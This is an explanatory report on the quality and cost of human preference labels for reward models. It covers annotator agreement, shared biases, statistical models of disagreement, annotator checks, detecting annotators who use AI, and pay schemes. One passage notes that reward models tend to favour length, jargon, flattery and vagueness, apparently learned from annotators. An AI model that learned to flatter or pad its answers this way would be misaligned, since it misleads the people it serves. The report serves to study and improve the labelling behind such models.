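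Ghafouri and colleagues make an exception for clear-cut comparisons. They leave open how common the problem is in other datasets and how much it affects trained models, and they do not show that removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. They argue against inattention as the explanation for their results, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

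Both datasets use ratings, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs. Evidence on pairs is limited. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people, who chose the same side again for 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones.

None of these tests can detect annotators who consistently read "helpful" in different ways. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether groups interpret the same item differently. The developer needs to know whether annotators want different things or only read the word differently, because personalising the model makes sense only in the first case.

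### High agreement from a shared bias

Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In the team whose members are independently wrong 16% of the time, two members agree on 73% of response pairs, and a majority of three is right on 93%. Members of another team might always choose the more confident response, which is the better one in 70% of pairs. They would agree on every pair but be right on only 70%, however many of them voted, so a buyer who chose between the teams by agreement rate would pick the less accurate one.

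Systematic errors also do more harm in training than random ones, as Reidsma and Carletta showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 items with known labels, chosen from five options, and corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

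When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low values of kappa. The mistakes had no pattern for it to learn, and the corrupted test labels caused some of its correct predictions to be counted as wrong. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. If the overuse was strong enough, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy, because the test labels contained the same pattern. This happened only when kappa was below about 0.55 if the features predicted the true label very well, but it could happen even above 0.8 if they predicted it weakly, so accepting any dataset with a kappa of 0.8 does not protect a buyer against this.

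Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in disagreements by testing whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. This doesn't work for a plain choice between two responses, because whenever two people disagree, one label is the opposite of the other. A buyer can instead check whether some feature of the responses predicts which one each annotator chose. If one annotator chose the longer response in 80% of disagreements with a colleague, the two probably weigh length differently. A bias that all annotators share equally doesn't show up in their disagreements, so finding it takes an outside check.

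Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and had crowdworkers mark errors in the answers. The researchers then marked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

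In another part of the study, crowdworkers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 when marking factual errors, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. Factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but this is weaker evidence of bias, since good answers may sound more assured. The models were early ones, and the researchers were not neutral judges because they knew what they were testing.

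Response length is the most familiar suspected source of disagreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several datasets in which annotators tended to pick the longer response, and research that found the same in public votes. The effect can be small, however. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites evidence that people reward answers that match their existing beliefs.

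A preference for length is not always a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that made reward models less sensitive to length but also less accurate at predicting human preferences. The corrected models failed more than twice as often on prompts where people wanted the longer response. *compar:IA* (2026), the report from the French government's public website for comparing language models, warns that long, confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes without being more informative. It adds that this effect is hard to separate from users' real preferences.

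Reward models tend to favor similar features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length, bullet points, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and suggests that models may have learned to favor some of these from annotators' choices.

### Disagreement as noise and as information

Developers usually treat disagreement as noise. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score for everyone, and a majority vote discards the dissenting labels. This approach is reasonable when one response is false or clearly worse, and it makes good use of a small budget.

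The opposing view is that disagreement reflects people's different needs and values, and that a majority vote discards this information. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Hidden Consensus*, using a small study in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three people judged whether each of three responses was acceptable. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most of the annotators accepted. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which may be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

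The 79% figure doesn't establish that groups hold different, coherent views. The participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The figure therefore shows that people accept most answers when they are allowed to. People can also find two answers acceptable and still prefer one. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for the argument, because some of them defend a losing response on local or practical grounds.

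Some developers combine the two views. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that are logically inconsistent but keeps differences of degree, as when one annotator rates the weaker response "normal" and another rates it "bad". Careless labels remain in the data if they are logically consistent.

### Statistical models that separate error from difference

The simplest model gives each annotator a reliability number, λ. Liu and colleagues describe this as a common extension of Bradley-Terry:

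P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−λ(r(A) − r(B)))

With a score gap of 1, an annotator with λ = 2 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and one with λ = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. Training can then give less weight to erratic annotators. But the model still assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so a careful annotator with minority tastes looks unreliable. Liu and colleagues also point out that a single number cannot describe an annotator who is reliable on one subject but not on another.

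Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, allow each group of annotators to have its own right answer. In their model, an annotator either gives the group's answer or labels carelessly, and the model estimates how often each person labels carelessly. They tested it on simulated data from 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. As the groups disagreed more often, models that assume a single right answer recovered fewer of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes a single right answer.

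The simulated annotators behaved as NUTMEG assumes, so this test favoured the method. On real data, NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions of how different groups rated politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness, possibly because opinions on it did not differ between the demographic groups the researchers used. The method also requires knowing each annotator's group and having enough labels from that group. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of annotators, but more than 15 would be necessary for a group making up 10%.

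*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates more sources of variation: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general habits, momentary lapses, and the annotator's stable reading of the item. The paper applies this breakdown to 500 items in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the answers, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

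If there is one truth per item, most of the variation in these reviews should come from difficult items. If annotators have separate truths, it should come mainly from who wrote the answer and from particular pairs of people who accept each other's reasoning. The variance was 1.16 for the reviewer's strictness, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for particular pairs of people, and 0.02 for who wrote the answer, which fits neither pattern. Chew and colleagues conclude that separate truths describe the data better, but four annotators are also very few for such an analysis. They warn that two people may keep agreeing because they share a mental shortcut or had the same training, so even a clear pattern would not prove that both readings are valid.

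Another approach builds disagreement into the reward model, which predicts both an average score r and a spread s for each response. The probability of preferring A is then

P = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model of this type from Zhang and colleagues predicted preferences on MultiPref as accurately as the standard model. When given one strongly divided pair and one agreed pair, it identified the divided one about 62% of the time. This beats the 50% expected from guessing, but it is not good enough to replace repeated labels.

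Preference pairs alone also cannot determine the size of the spread. With a score gap of 1 and a spread of 1 for both responses, P is 76%. If the gap and both spreads double, P is still 76%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two extra labels per response are enough to determine it, one for whether the response clears a low bar for quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar at 2, and a response clears them with probabilities of 84% and 16%. Its average score and its spread must then both be 1. Adding such labels improved reward models on four datasets, although the labels came from other reward models and AI judges, not from annotators asked to use the two bars.

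Hidden groups of annotators raise a similar difficulty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two responses are not enough to identify these groups, and that annotators would have to rank three or more responses. A developer who suspects such groups therefore has to plan for these rankings before collecting the data.

### Whose judgement the labels should record

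We cannot use statistics to decide whether a minority opinion should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on the annotators' role. Annotators may be applying the developer's standard to cases the developer has no time to judge, giving evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or acting as a representative panel with some authority to decide how the model behaves.

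The meaning of an 84 to 16 split depends on the annotators' role. If they are applying the developer's standard, the developer can decide the answer, even in favour of the 16%. On a question of fact, a large majority is good evidence as long as their errors are independent, though an expert may know better. If the aim is to learn what a community prefers, the split is the answer, and the training data should preserve it. A representative panel might settle the question by majority vote, but Coyne says this needs a moral argument about fairness as well as a statistical one.

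Agreement is therefore a suitable test of quality for labels that apply the developer's standard or report facts. Coyne advises against using it when annotators represent a public, whose members have no reason to agree. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences, so it made sense to screen annotators partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers used their own idea of helpfulness, so their 63% agreement with Anthropic's researchers is not necessarily a fault.

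Many instructions leave the annotator's role unclear. Annotators asked to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy, their own opinion or a guess at what most people think. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains the low agreement in published studies, and recommends splitting the task into separate questions. A developer could ask which response is more accurate, which better follows its policy, and which the annotator would rather receive. Low agreement on accuracy or policy would be a reason to improve the instructions or the annotators' training, while low agreement on the last question may simply show that people want different things.

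## How to check individual annotators

An agreement figure describes the whole team. If two people in a team of ten guess on every pair, and the other eight agree with one another 73% of the time, the team's average is 64%. The buyer can see that something is wrong, but not who is guessing. To find out, the buyer can compare each person's labels with an expert's, insert questions with known answers, or show each person the same pair twice.

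### Screening before hiring

When OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT in 2022, for example, it had applicants flag sensitive text and rank model responses, then compared their answers with its researchers' answers. Applicants also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but the final choice was subjective.

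Such a cutoff is imprecise when the test is short. An applicant whose long-run agreement is 75% will usually score between 67% and 83% on a test of 100 comparisons. The cutoff may also turn away careful people without making labels more consistent, since annotators who had not taken OpenAI's test agreed with one another slightly more often than those who had passed it.

In Coyne's terms, a test like this is appropriate for annotators who are meant to apply the developer's standard. If the annotators are meant to represent the public, the test removes some of the people whose views the buyer wanted.

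Screening also measures effort only on the day of the test, when applicants have the most reason to try hard, so the buyer needs to keep checking annotators as they work.

### How the checks work

In an expert check, the buyer randomly samples an annotator's finished labels. An expert labels the same pairs without seeing the annotator's answers, and the buyer counts the matches. The annotator cannot prepare for this, because the buyer chooses the sample afterwards. However, expert time is expensive, and a mismatch on a close pair may be a difference of opinion rather than a mistake.

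Known-answer questions, also called golden questions, are pairs with a prepared answer that the buyer mixes in with the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, require that the answer be beyond reasonable dispute and that the question look like all the others. To find candidates, they use a reward model and keep the pairs for which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. An expert can then remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six datasets they tested, when they took the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of them. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

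The answers may need updating when the instructions change. OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness first when they produced the InstructGPT training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the right answer to some questions would have changed.

The buyer can measure an annotator's self-consistency by putting some pairs in their queue twice, well apart, and counting how often they choose the same response. The order of the two responses should be random each time, as when measuring agreement between annotators. Repeating 10% of the pairs adds 10% to the number of labels the buyer pays for, but the check doesn't require an expert.

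### How many pairs each check needs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare expert checks and repeated pairs using a simple model of attention. An annotator attends to a share η (eta) of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The probability of matching the expert on a pair is then

(1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. If a careful annotator would choose response A with probability p, and the expert would choose it with probability q, then c is the average of (2p − 1) × (2q − 1). On a pair where both probabilities are 90%, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On a pair where both are 60%, it is only 0.04, so a careful annotator matches the expert 52% of the time, hardly more often than someone guessing.

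For repeated pairs, the probability that the annotator gives the same label twice is

(1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

where δ (delta) measures honest inconsistency. A fully attentive annotator changes the answer on a share δ/2 of repeated pairs. Someone who guesses every time changes it on half of them.

Suppose the buyer wants to distinguish an annotator who attends to every pair from one who attends to 80%. The buyer accepts a 5% risk of failing the attentive annotator (a false alarm) and a 10% risk of passing the other (a miss). If the two annotators pass an individual check with probabilities p₁ and p₀, the number of checks is approximately

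n = [(1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1.282 × √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With an expert check and c = 0.2, the attentive annotator agrees with the expert on 60% of pairs, and the other annotator agrees with the expert on 58%. The numerator is 1.44 and the gap is 0.02, so n is (1.44 / 0.02)², or about 5,200 pairs. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to recheck more than five weeks of their work.

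With repeated pairs and δ = 0.1, the attentive annotator gives the same label 95% of the time and the other annotator 86%. By the formula, the buyer needs 80 pairs, but the formula is a little inaccurate for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives 91. The buyer would fail anyone who changed 9 or more of the 91 answers. On average, the attentive annotator would change between 4 and 5 answers, and the other about 13.

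The advantage of repeated pairs depends on these values of c and δ. The two formulas are identical when c equals 1 − δ, so repeats work better than expert checks only when annotators agree with themselves more than careful annotators agree with the expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect this to be normal for preference data. But c = 0.2 applies to unusually close pairs, on which careful annotators match the expert only 60% of the time. At a more typical 73%, c is 0.46 and about 830 expert checks are enough.

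Assuming δ = 0.1 may also be optimistic. If the ten people retested in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were attentive both times, δ was about 0.52 for their strong preferences and higher for their slight ones. At 0.52, the buyer would need about 750 repeats. Ten people are too few to settle the value, and some may have been inattentive, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that δ is the same for close pairs as for clear ones.

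| Check | Full attention | 80% attention | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, very close pairs (c = 0.2) | 60% | 58% | about 5,200 |
| Expert, more typical pairs (c = 0.46) | 73% | 68% | about 830 |
| Known-answer questions (c = 0.9) | 95% | 86% | about 90 |
| Repeated pairs, little inconsistency (δ = 0.1) | 95% | 86% | about 90 |
| Repeated pairs, more inconsistency (δ = 0.52) | 74% | 69% | about 750 |

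Known-answer questions work well here because the buyer chooses pairs with a high c, so the result measures attention on easy pairs. In the model, an annotator is equally attentive to every pair, but a real annotator who reads short, easy pairs and guesses on long ones could pass every known-answer question.

### The estimate of 100 to 500 expert checks

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per annotator, fewer than the 5,200 in the example, would reduce the errors to a reasonable level on the PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets. Far fewer would be enough on a fourth dataset, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. They consider even a few hundred checks per annotator per week impractical, since a company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts label the data instead.

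These figures are a best-case bound. However the expert makes the decision, the risks of a false alarm and a miss must add up to at least

½ × e^(−n × D)

where D measures how different the two annotators' labels look statistically. On close pairs D is tiny, because careful choices look much like coin tosses. The bound allows the expert to know the exact probability that a careful annotator would choose each response, whereas a real expert has only an opinion.

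Even an expert with this knowledge may need many more pairs than the bound. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of people prefer one of the responses and the expert always identifies which one, so c = 0.2. For a combined risk of 15%, the bound is about 1,450 pairs, but the best possible test needs about 5,200.

The probabilities that Liu, Wang and colleagues used for their estimate were also approximations. They calculated these probabilities from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, human ratings for HelpSteer, and GPT-4's ratings for UltraFeedback, rather than from many people's votes on each pair.

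### How an annotator can pass without doing the work

An annotator who always picks the longer response gives the same answer every time a pair is repeated. With δ = 0.1, the formula for repeated pairs would estimate this person's attention at 111%. Comparing the annotator with an expert may not reveal the habit either. If the expert prefers the longer response in 70% of pairs, the annotator matches the expert 70% of the time, close to the 73% of a careful colleague. The buyer can catch this habit with known-answer questions where the shorter response is clearly better.

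Memory also makes repeated pairs less informative, because people can remember a guess and repeat it without reading the pair. Still, Liu, Wang and colleagues treat an annotator who remembers every preference as the ideal case, with δ = 0. If both annotators in the example remember and repeat their earlier answer on half the repeated pairs, self-agreement rises to 97.5% for the attentive annotator and 93% for the other, and the buyer needs roughly twice as many repeats to distinguish them. A longer interval between repeats weakens memory, but it also gives people more time to change their minds.

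Known-answer questions fail if annotators recognise them, because annotators can then save their effort for those questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared disguised checks with obvious ones in a study of 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person judged which response was safer in each of nine pairs, two of which were checks. For half the participants, the checks were disguised as ordinary pairs but had a clear answer. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular response. All participants knew that a bonus depended on the checks.

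| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed a check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised checks separated careful from careless people better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. This is modest evidence because one wrong answer out of seven lowers a person's accuracy by 14 points. Some careful people may also have failed the instruction checks. The researchers chose the required response at random, so it could be the more harmful one, and someone who judged safety properly but overlooked the instruction would then fail. The seven other pairs all had fairly clear answers, so the experiment does not show how well either kind of check predicts work on close pairs.

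A buyer can also estimate self-consistency without asking annotators to label anything twice. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) gave a language model ten of an annotator's labels and had it predict the others. They removed annotators whose labels it predicted poorly, treating them as inconsistent. The method needs no second annotator, so it can keep someone with unusual but steady opinions. In their tests on offensive comments, a moderate cutoff kept about 70% of annotators in one dataset and 55% in the other. The remaining labels were easier to predict than those left by CrowdTruth, an older method that scores annotators by their agreement with others. For example, the prediction score (F1, where 1 is perfect) for Democratic annotators in the smaller dataset was 0.62, compared with 0.45 for CrowdTruth.

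Part of that improvement is circular, because the researchers removed the people whose labels the model predicted poorly and then used the same model to judge the result. The test can also rely on very few labels. In the larger dataset, each set of 20 comments went to the same five people, so an annotator with one set had only ten labels left to predict. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish real inconsistency from a justified difference between two labels. Someone who always picked the longer response would probably also pass this test.

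### Annotators who hand the work to AI

Some annotators let a language model choose for them. The best recent figures on this come from surveys, not preference labelling. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. It flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific as using AI, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating does little to rule out AI use. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, possibly because they were working together. The samples are small, and trained contractors may behave differently.

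Annotators are sometimes allowed to use AI. The annotation guideline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, mentions both language models and web search. But AI assistance changes the labels even when it is allowed. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, people who saw a model's suggested labels were no faster but felt more confident. They often adopted the suggestions, which moved their labels towards the model's. Models tested against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people working alone.

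An annotator who copies an AI model's answers can pass all the checks described so far. The known-answer questions are the pairs easiest for a reward model, so a good language model will probably answer them correctly. It will also tend to choose the same response when given a pair again, especially if the annotator sets it to answer with little randomness. Comparison with an expert may even favour the copier. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's labels on a preference dataset were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

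To detect annotators who use AI to choose their labels, Zhang, Pang and colleagues have the buyer label the pairs with an AI model, then look for agreement between annotators that the AI labels don't explain. Among pairs on which the AI gave the same answer, an annotator gains a point for matching a colleague's answer on the same pair and loses one for matching the colleague's answer on a different pair. Software that detects AI-written text does not help here, because a preference label contains no text to analyse.

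Suppose the AI model chose response A on a group of pairs, and careful annotators all agree with it on 80% of the pairs and disagree on the other 20%. Two careful annotators always match on the same pair, and match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time on different pairs, so their average score is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Someone who copies the model always answers A, and matches a careful annotator 80% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, so their average score is 0. Someone who guesses also scores 0 on average.

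To test the method, the researchers took 10,461 preference pairs and replaced some annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen real annotator scored above a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is no better than chance. The method averaged 85%, compared with 65% to 70% for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of simulations, the method scored about 77%, while the alternatives fell to 45% or below, usually rating cheaters above real annotators.

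The test favoured the method, because the buyer's labels came from the same model that the simulated cheaters used. When the models differ, more of the agreement between cheaters remains unexplained. The buyer may not need to label every pair with AI, though, since labelling half of them was usually enough to beat the standard method based on agreement between annotators.

The method also relies on people sharing judgements that the AI model lacks. The researchers found this with GPT-4 and several smaller models, but it may be less true of current ones. Annotators who read each pair and combine their own judgement with the AI's answer are also harder to detect than those who only copy it.

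### Linking pay to the checks

Liu, Wang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to replace these checks with pay based on the trained model's performance, because developers mix one person's labels with those of other annotators and often with AI-generated data. The results also arrive late and are spread over dozens of evaluations, so a buyer cannot trace a good or bad score to one annotator.

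They therefore study pay based on the checks. In their model, attention takes effort, and the company sees only the results of n checks. They compare two simple schemes, a fixed bonus for passing the assessment and pay that rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure both against what the company could achieve if it could observe attention directly.

The company's shortfall from this benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of checks, and no other scheme can make it shrink faster. With a fixed bonus, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to 25% of its original size under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a fixed bonus. These rates don't show which scheme is better for a small number of checks.

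The fixed bonus improves slowly because annotators can safely aim closer to the pass mark as the assessment becomes more precise, so some risk of failing through bad luck remains. In the model, annotators dislike risk, so the company must pay them extra to accept it. If they did not mind risk, proportional pay could reach the benchmark with any number of checks.

In one simulation, a company assessed annotators on 100 repeated pairs, and the best of 30 bonus schemes set the pass mark at 85% self-agreement. Under this scheme, the simulated annotator attended to 82% of pairs, enough for an expected self-agreement of 90%. With the same assumed costs and benefits, a company that could observe attention would have aimed for 94%.

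More informative checks help under both schemes. In this theory, the information in one check is

c² / (1 − c²η²)

with 1 − δ in place of c for repeated pairs. At 94% attention, a repeated pair with δ = 0.1 is worth almost 70 expert checks with c = 0.2. That advantage again disappears if people are much less consistent than the example assumes.

Liu, Cai and colleagues find a similar rate for bonuses based on known-answer questions. One advantage they see in a fixed bonus is that its pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much effort annotators choose. This is also a theoretical result. Everyone in the Prolific experiment could earn the bonus, so there was no comparison group without it to show whether it improved their work.

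Tying pay to a check rewards annotators for whatever the check measures. If pay depends on self-consistency, an annotator who always picks the longer response earns the maximum with almost no effort, which is more than a careful annotator who sometimes changes their mind about a close pair.

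## How to measure throughput and cost, and what a label is worth

A buyer who knows which annotators work carefully must still decide whether their labels are worth the price. Dividing the hourly wage by the number of labels per hour gives a first estimate, but it ignores the labels the buyer throws away and the accuracy of the rest.

### Speed, rejections and the full cost

The median time per pair shows how long a typical judgment takes, but the mean is better for planning because a few slow pairs can take up a lot of paid time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators judged pairs from Anthropic's data, with a median time of 47 to 48 seconds and a mean of 56 to 57. A buyer planning from the median would expect about 75 labels an hour from each annotator and get about 63.

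The rejection rate is the share of labels the buyer discards. Throughput is the number of usable labels divided by all the hours worked, including training and review. The cost per usable label is the buyer's total spending divided by the number of usable labels.

In an invented example, ten annotators earn $30 an hour and take 3 minutes per pair, so the annotation time for each label costs $1.50. They produce 10,000 labels in 500 hours, for $15,000. Training each annotator for five hours adds $1,500, and 50 hours of checks by a reviewer who earns $60 an hour add $3,000. If the buyer rejects 15% of the labels, the remaining 8,500 cost $2.29 each, and throughput falls from 20 labels an hour to 14 when training and review hours are included. If 1,500 of those labels are repeats, the buyer has 7,000 labelled pairs at $2.79 each, almost twice the cost of the annotation time alone.

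Real projects can have higher overheads. For *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA collected up to five labels per sample, kept three, and had people review every annotation at least twice. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if even one annotator called both responses invalid. More than 6,400 people worked on that dataset, which has about 40,000 pairs with three to five labels each, or an average of about 19 to 32 labels per person on the pairs that were kept. Training each person for an hour at $30 would add $1 or more to the cost of each label, and most people would have labelled too few pairs for the individual checks described above.

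OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 that quality-control questions and discarded work can easily cost more than the labels in a short project. A buyer can spread this cost over later projects by keeping good annotators.

### Published times and prices

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues paid 300 crowdworkers $3 each to complete a tutorial and label 10 pairs. That is $0.30 per label, or $0.90 per pair with three labels, before the recruitment website's fee.

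Specialists cost far more. On December 5, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs reported median advertised rates of $50 an hour for all AI training work (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026) and $60 for programming (*AI Training Coding Jobs*, 2026). For law, medicine and finance, the site's *AI Training Rate Card* lists median rates from $24 to $300, depending on the platform. The headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure.

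Many people earn much less than these adverts suggest. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed survey of 160 US data workers, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Outlook Business' *Googles AI moderators fired for demanding better pay trying to unionise* cites a Wired report that experienced raters of Google's AI earned $28 to $32 an hour, while later recruits hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22.

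The cost of a label depends as much on the time it takes as on the rater's wage. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper account of a Google rater who had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words. The table shows the wage cost of one label at three rates of pay, excluding training, review and the vendor's margin.

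| Hourly pay | 48 seconds per pair | 5 minutes per pair | 15 minutes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (median in the US survey) | $0.20 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $50 (median advertised rate) | $0.67 | $4.17 | $12.50 |
| $300 (highest platform median in law, medicine and finance) | $4.00 | $25.00 | $75.00 |

Measured prices for AI labels are hard to find. Lambert's figure of less than one cent is an estimate, and the price depends on how much the model writes before it answers. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, labeling a 1,000-token pair would cost about $0.002 if the model answers immediately and $0.022 if it first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

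### The price of a unit of information

Cheap labels often contain more errors, so a buyer needs to weigh price against accuracy. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and each annotator independently gets it wrong at rate e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². With balanced labels, kappa is twice that minus 1, so

κ = 2 × [(1 − e)² + e²] − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

The same number measures how much a label is worth in training. Take a group of pairs that look close to the reward model, where the more detailed response is right with probability p, slightly above 50%. Annotators choose the detailed response with probability

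(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

Labeling errors at a rate of e multiply the tilt towards the detailed response by 1 − 2e but leave the random variation in the labels about the same. Measuring the tilt as precisely as with error-free labels therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, so each label is worth (1 − 2e)² of an error-free one. At a 16% error rate, 100 labels are worth 46 error-free labels.

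If one error-free label on such a pair counts as one unit of information, the price per unit is the price of a label divided by kappa. In an invented example, a crowdworker charges $0.75 per label and has a kappa of 0.25 (a 25% error rate), while a specialist charges $7.50 and has a kappa of 0.64 (a 10% error rate). A unit of information then costs 0.75 / 0.25 = $3.00 from the crowdworker and 7.50 / 0.64, or about $11.70, from the specialist. The specialist would have to charge less than $1.92 per label to be cheaper per unit.

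The result changes if preparing a pair is expensive, for example because an expert has to write the prompt. With a preparation cost of $5 per pair, one crowdworker label per pair costs (5 + 0.75) / 0.25 = $23.00 per unit, and one specialist label per pair costs (5 + 7.50) / 0.64 = $19.53 per unit.

### When the calculation fails

The formula requires annotators to make their errors independently. If their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), kappa is

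κ = (1 − 2e)² + 4e(1 − e) × ρ

When annotators have a 25% error rate, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises kappa from 0.25 to 0.475 without making the labels more accurate. The crowdworker's information then appears to cost $1.58 per unit instead of $3.00. Buying more labels will not correct the shared bias if it follows a pattern that the reward model can learn, such as a preference for longer responses.

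It also fails on questions that only specialists can judge. A crowdworker who guesses has an error rate of 50% and a kappa of 0, so the label is worthless. A wrong answer that sounds right to most laypeople is more dangerous. If each of them picks it 75% of the time, kappa is 0.25, the same as for people who are right 75% of the time, because the formula squares the difference from chance. More labels would then push the model towards the wrong answer. A buyer can find this problem only by comparing crowdworkers with specialists subject by subject, because an overall average can hide it.

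Even with independent errors, kappa overstates the value of noisy labels on clear pairs. If the correct predicted probability that one response is preferred is 95%, a label with a 16% error rate carries only 14% of the information in an error-free label, rather than the 46% that kappa implies. The specialist's cost disadvantage is smaller on these pairs, at about $30 per unit against $13 for the crowdworker.

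### Relabelling a pair or buying a new one

Suppose a buyer can afford three more labels from annotators with a 16% error rate. If all three go to one pair, the majority is wrong 6.9% of the time, so the result is worth (1 − 2 × 0.069)² = 0.74 units. Keeping the vote counts instead of only the majority raises this to 0.77. Labeling three new pairs once each gives 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.16)² = 1.39 units, almost twice as much.

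These figures apply when new pairs cost nothing to prepare and each pair has one right answer. If people have different preferences, a second label records another person's preference and can be worth as much as the first. If pairs are expensive to prepare, relabelling becomes more attractive. In the example with $5 pairs, collecting five crowdworker labels per pair instead of one lowers the cost per unit from $23.00 to $13.92, compared with $19.53 for the specialist. If the crowdworkers' errors are independent, the majority of those five labels is about as accurate as one specialist label, and the five labels together cost half as much.

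In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) tested whether it is better to relabel existing examples or add new ones. They took 12 classification datasets, flipped some labels at random, and trained decision trees on them. On a dataset about mushrooms, relabelling 100 existing examples worked better than adding new ones when labels were 60% accurate. With 50 examples and labels that were 80% accurate, adding new examples worked better. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, and labels were 60% accurate, five labels per example beat one on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

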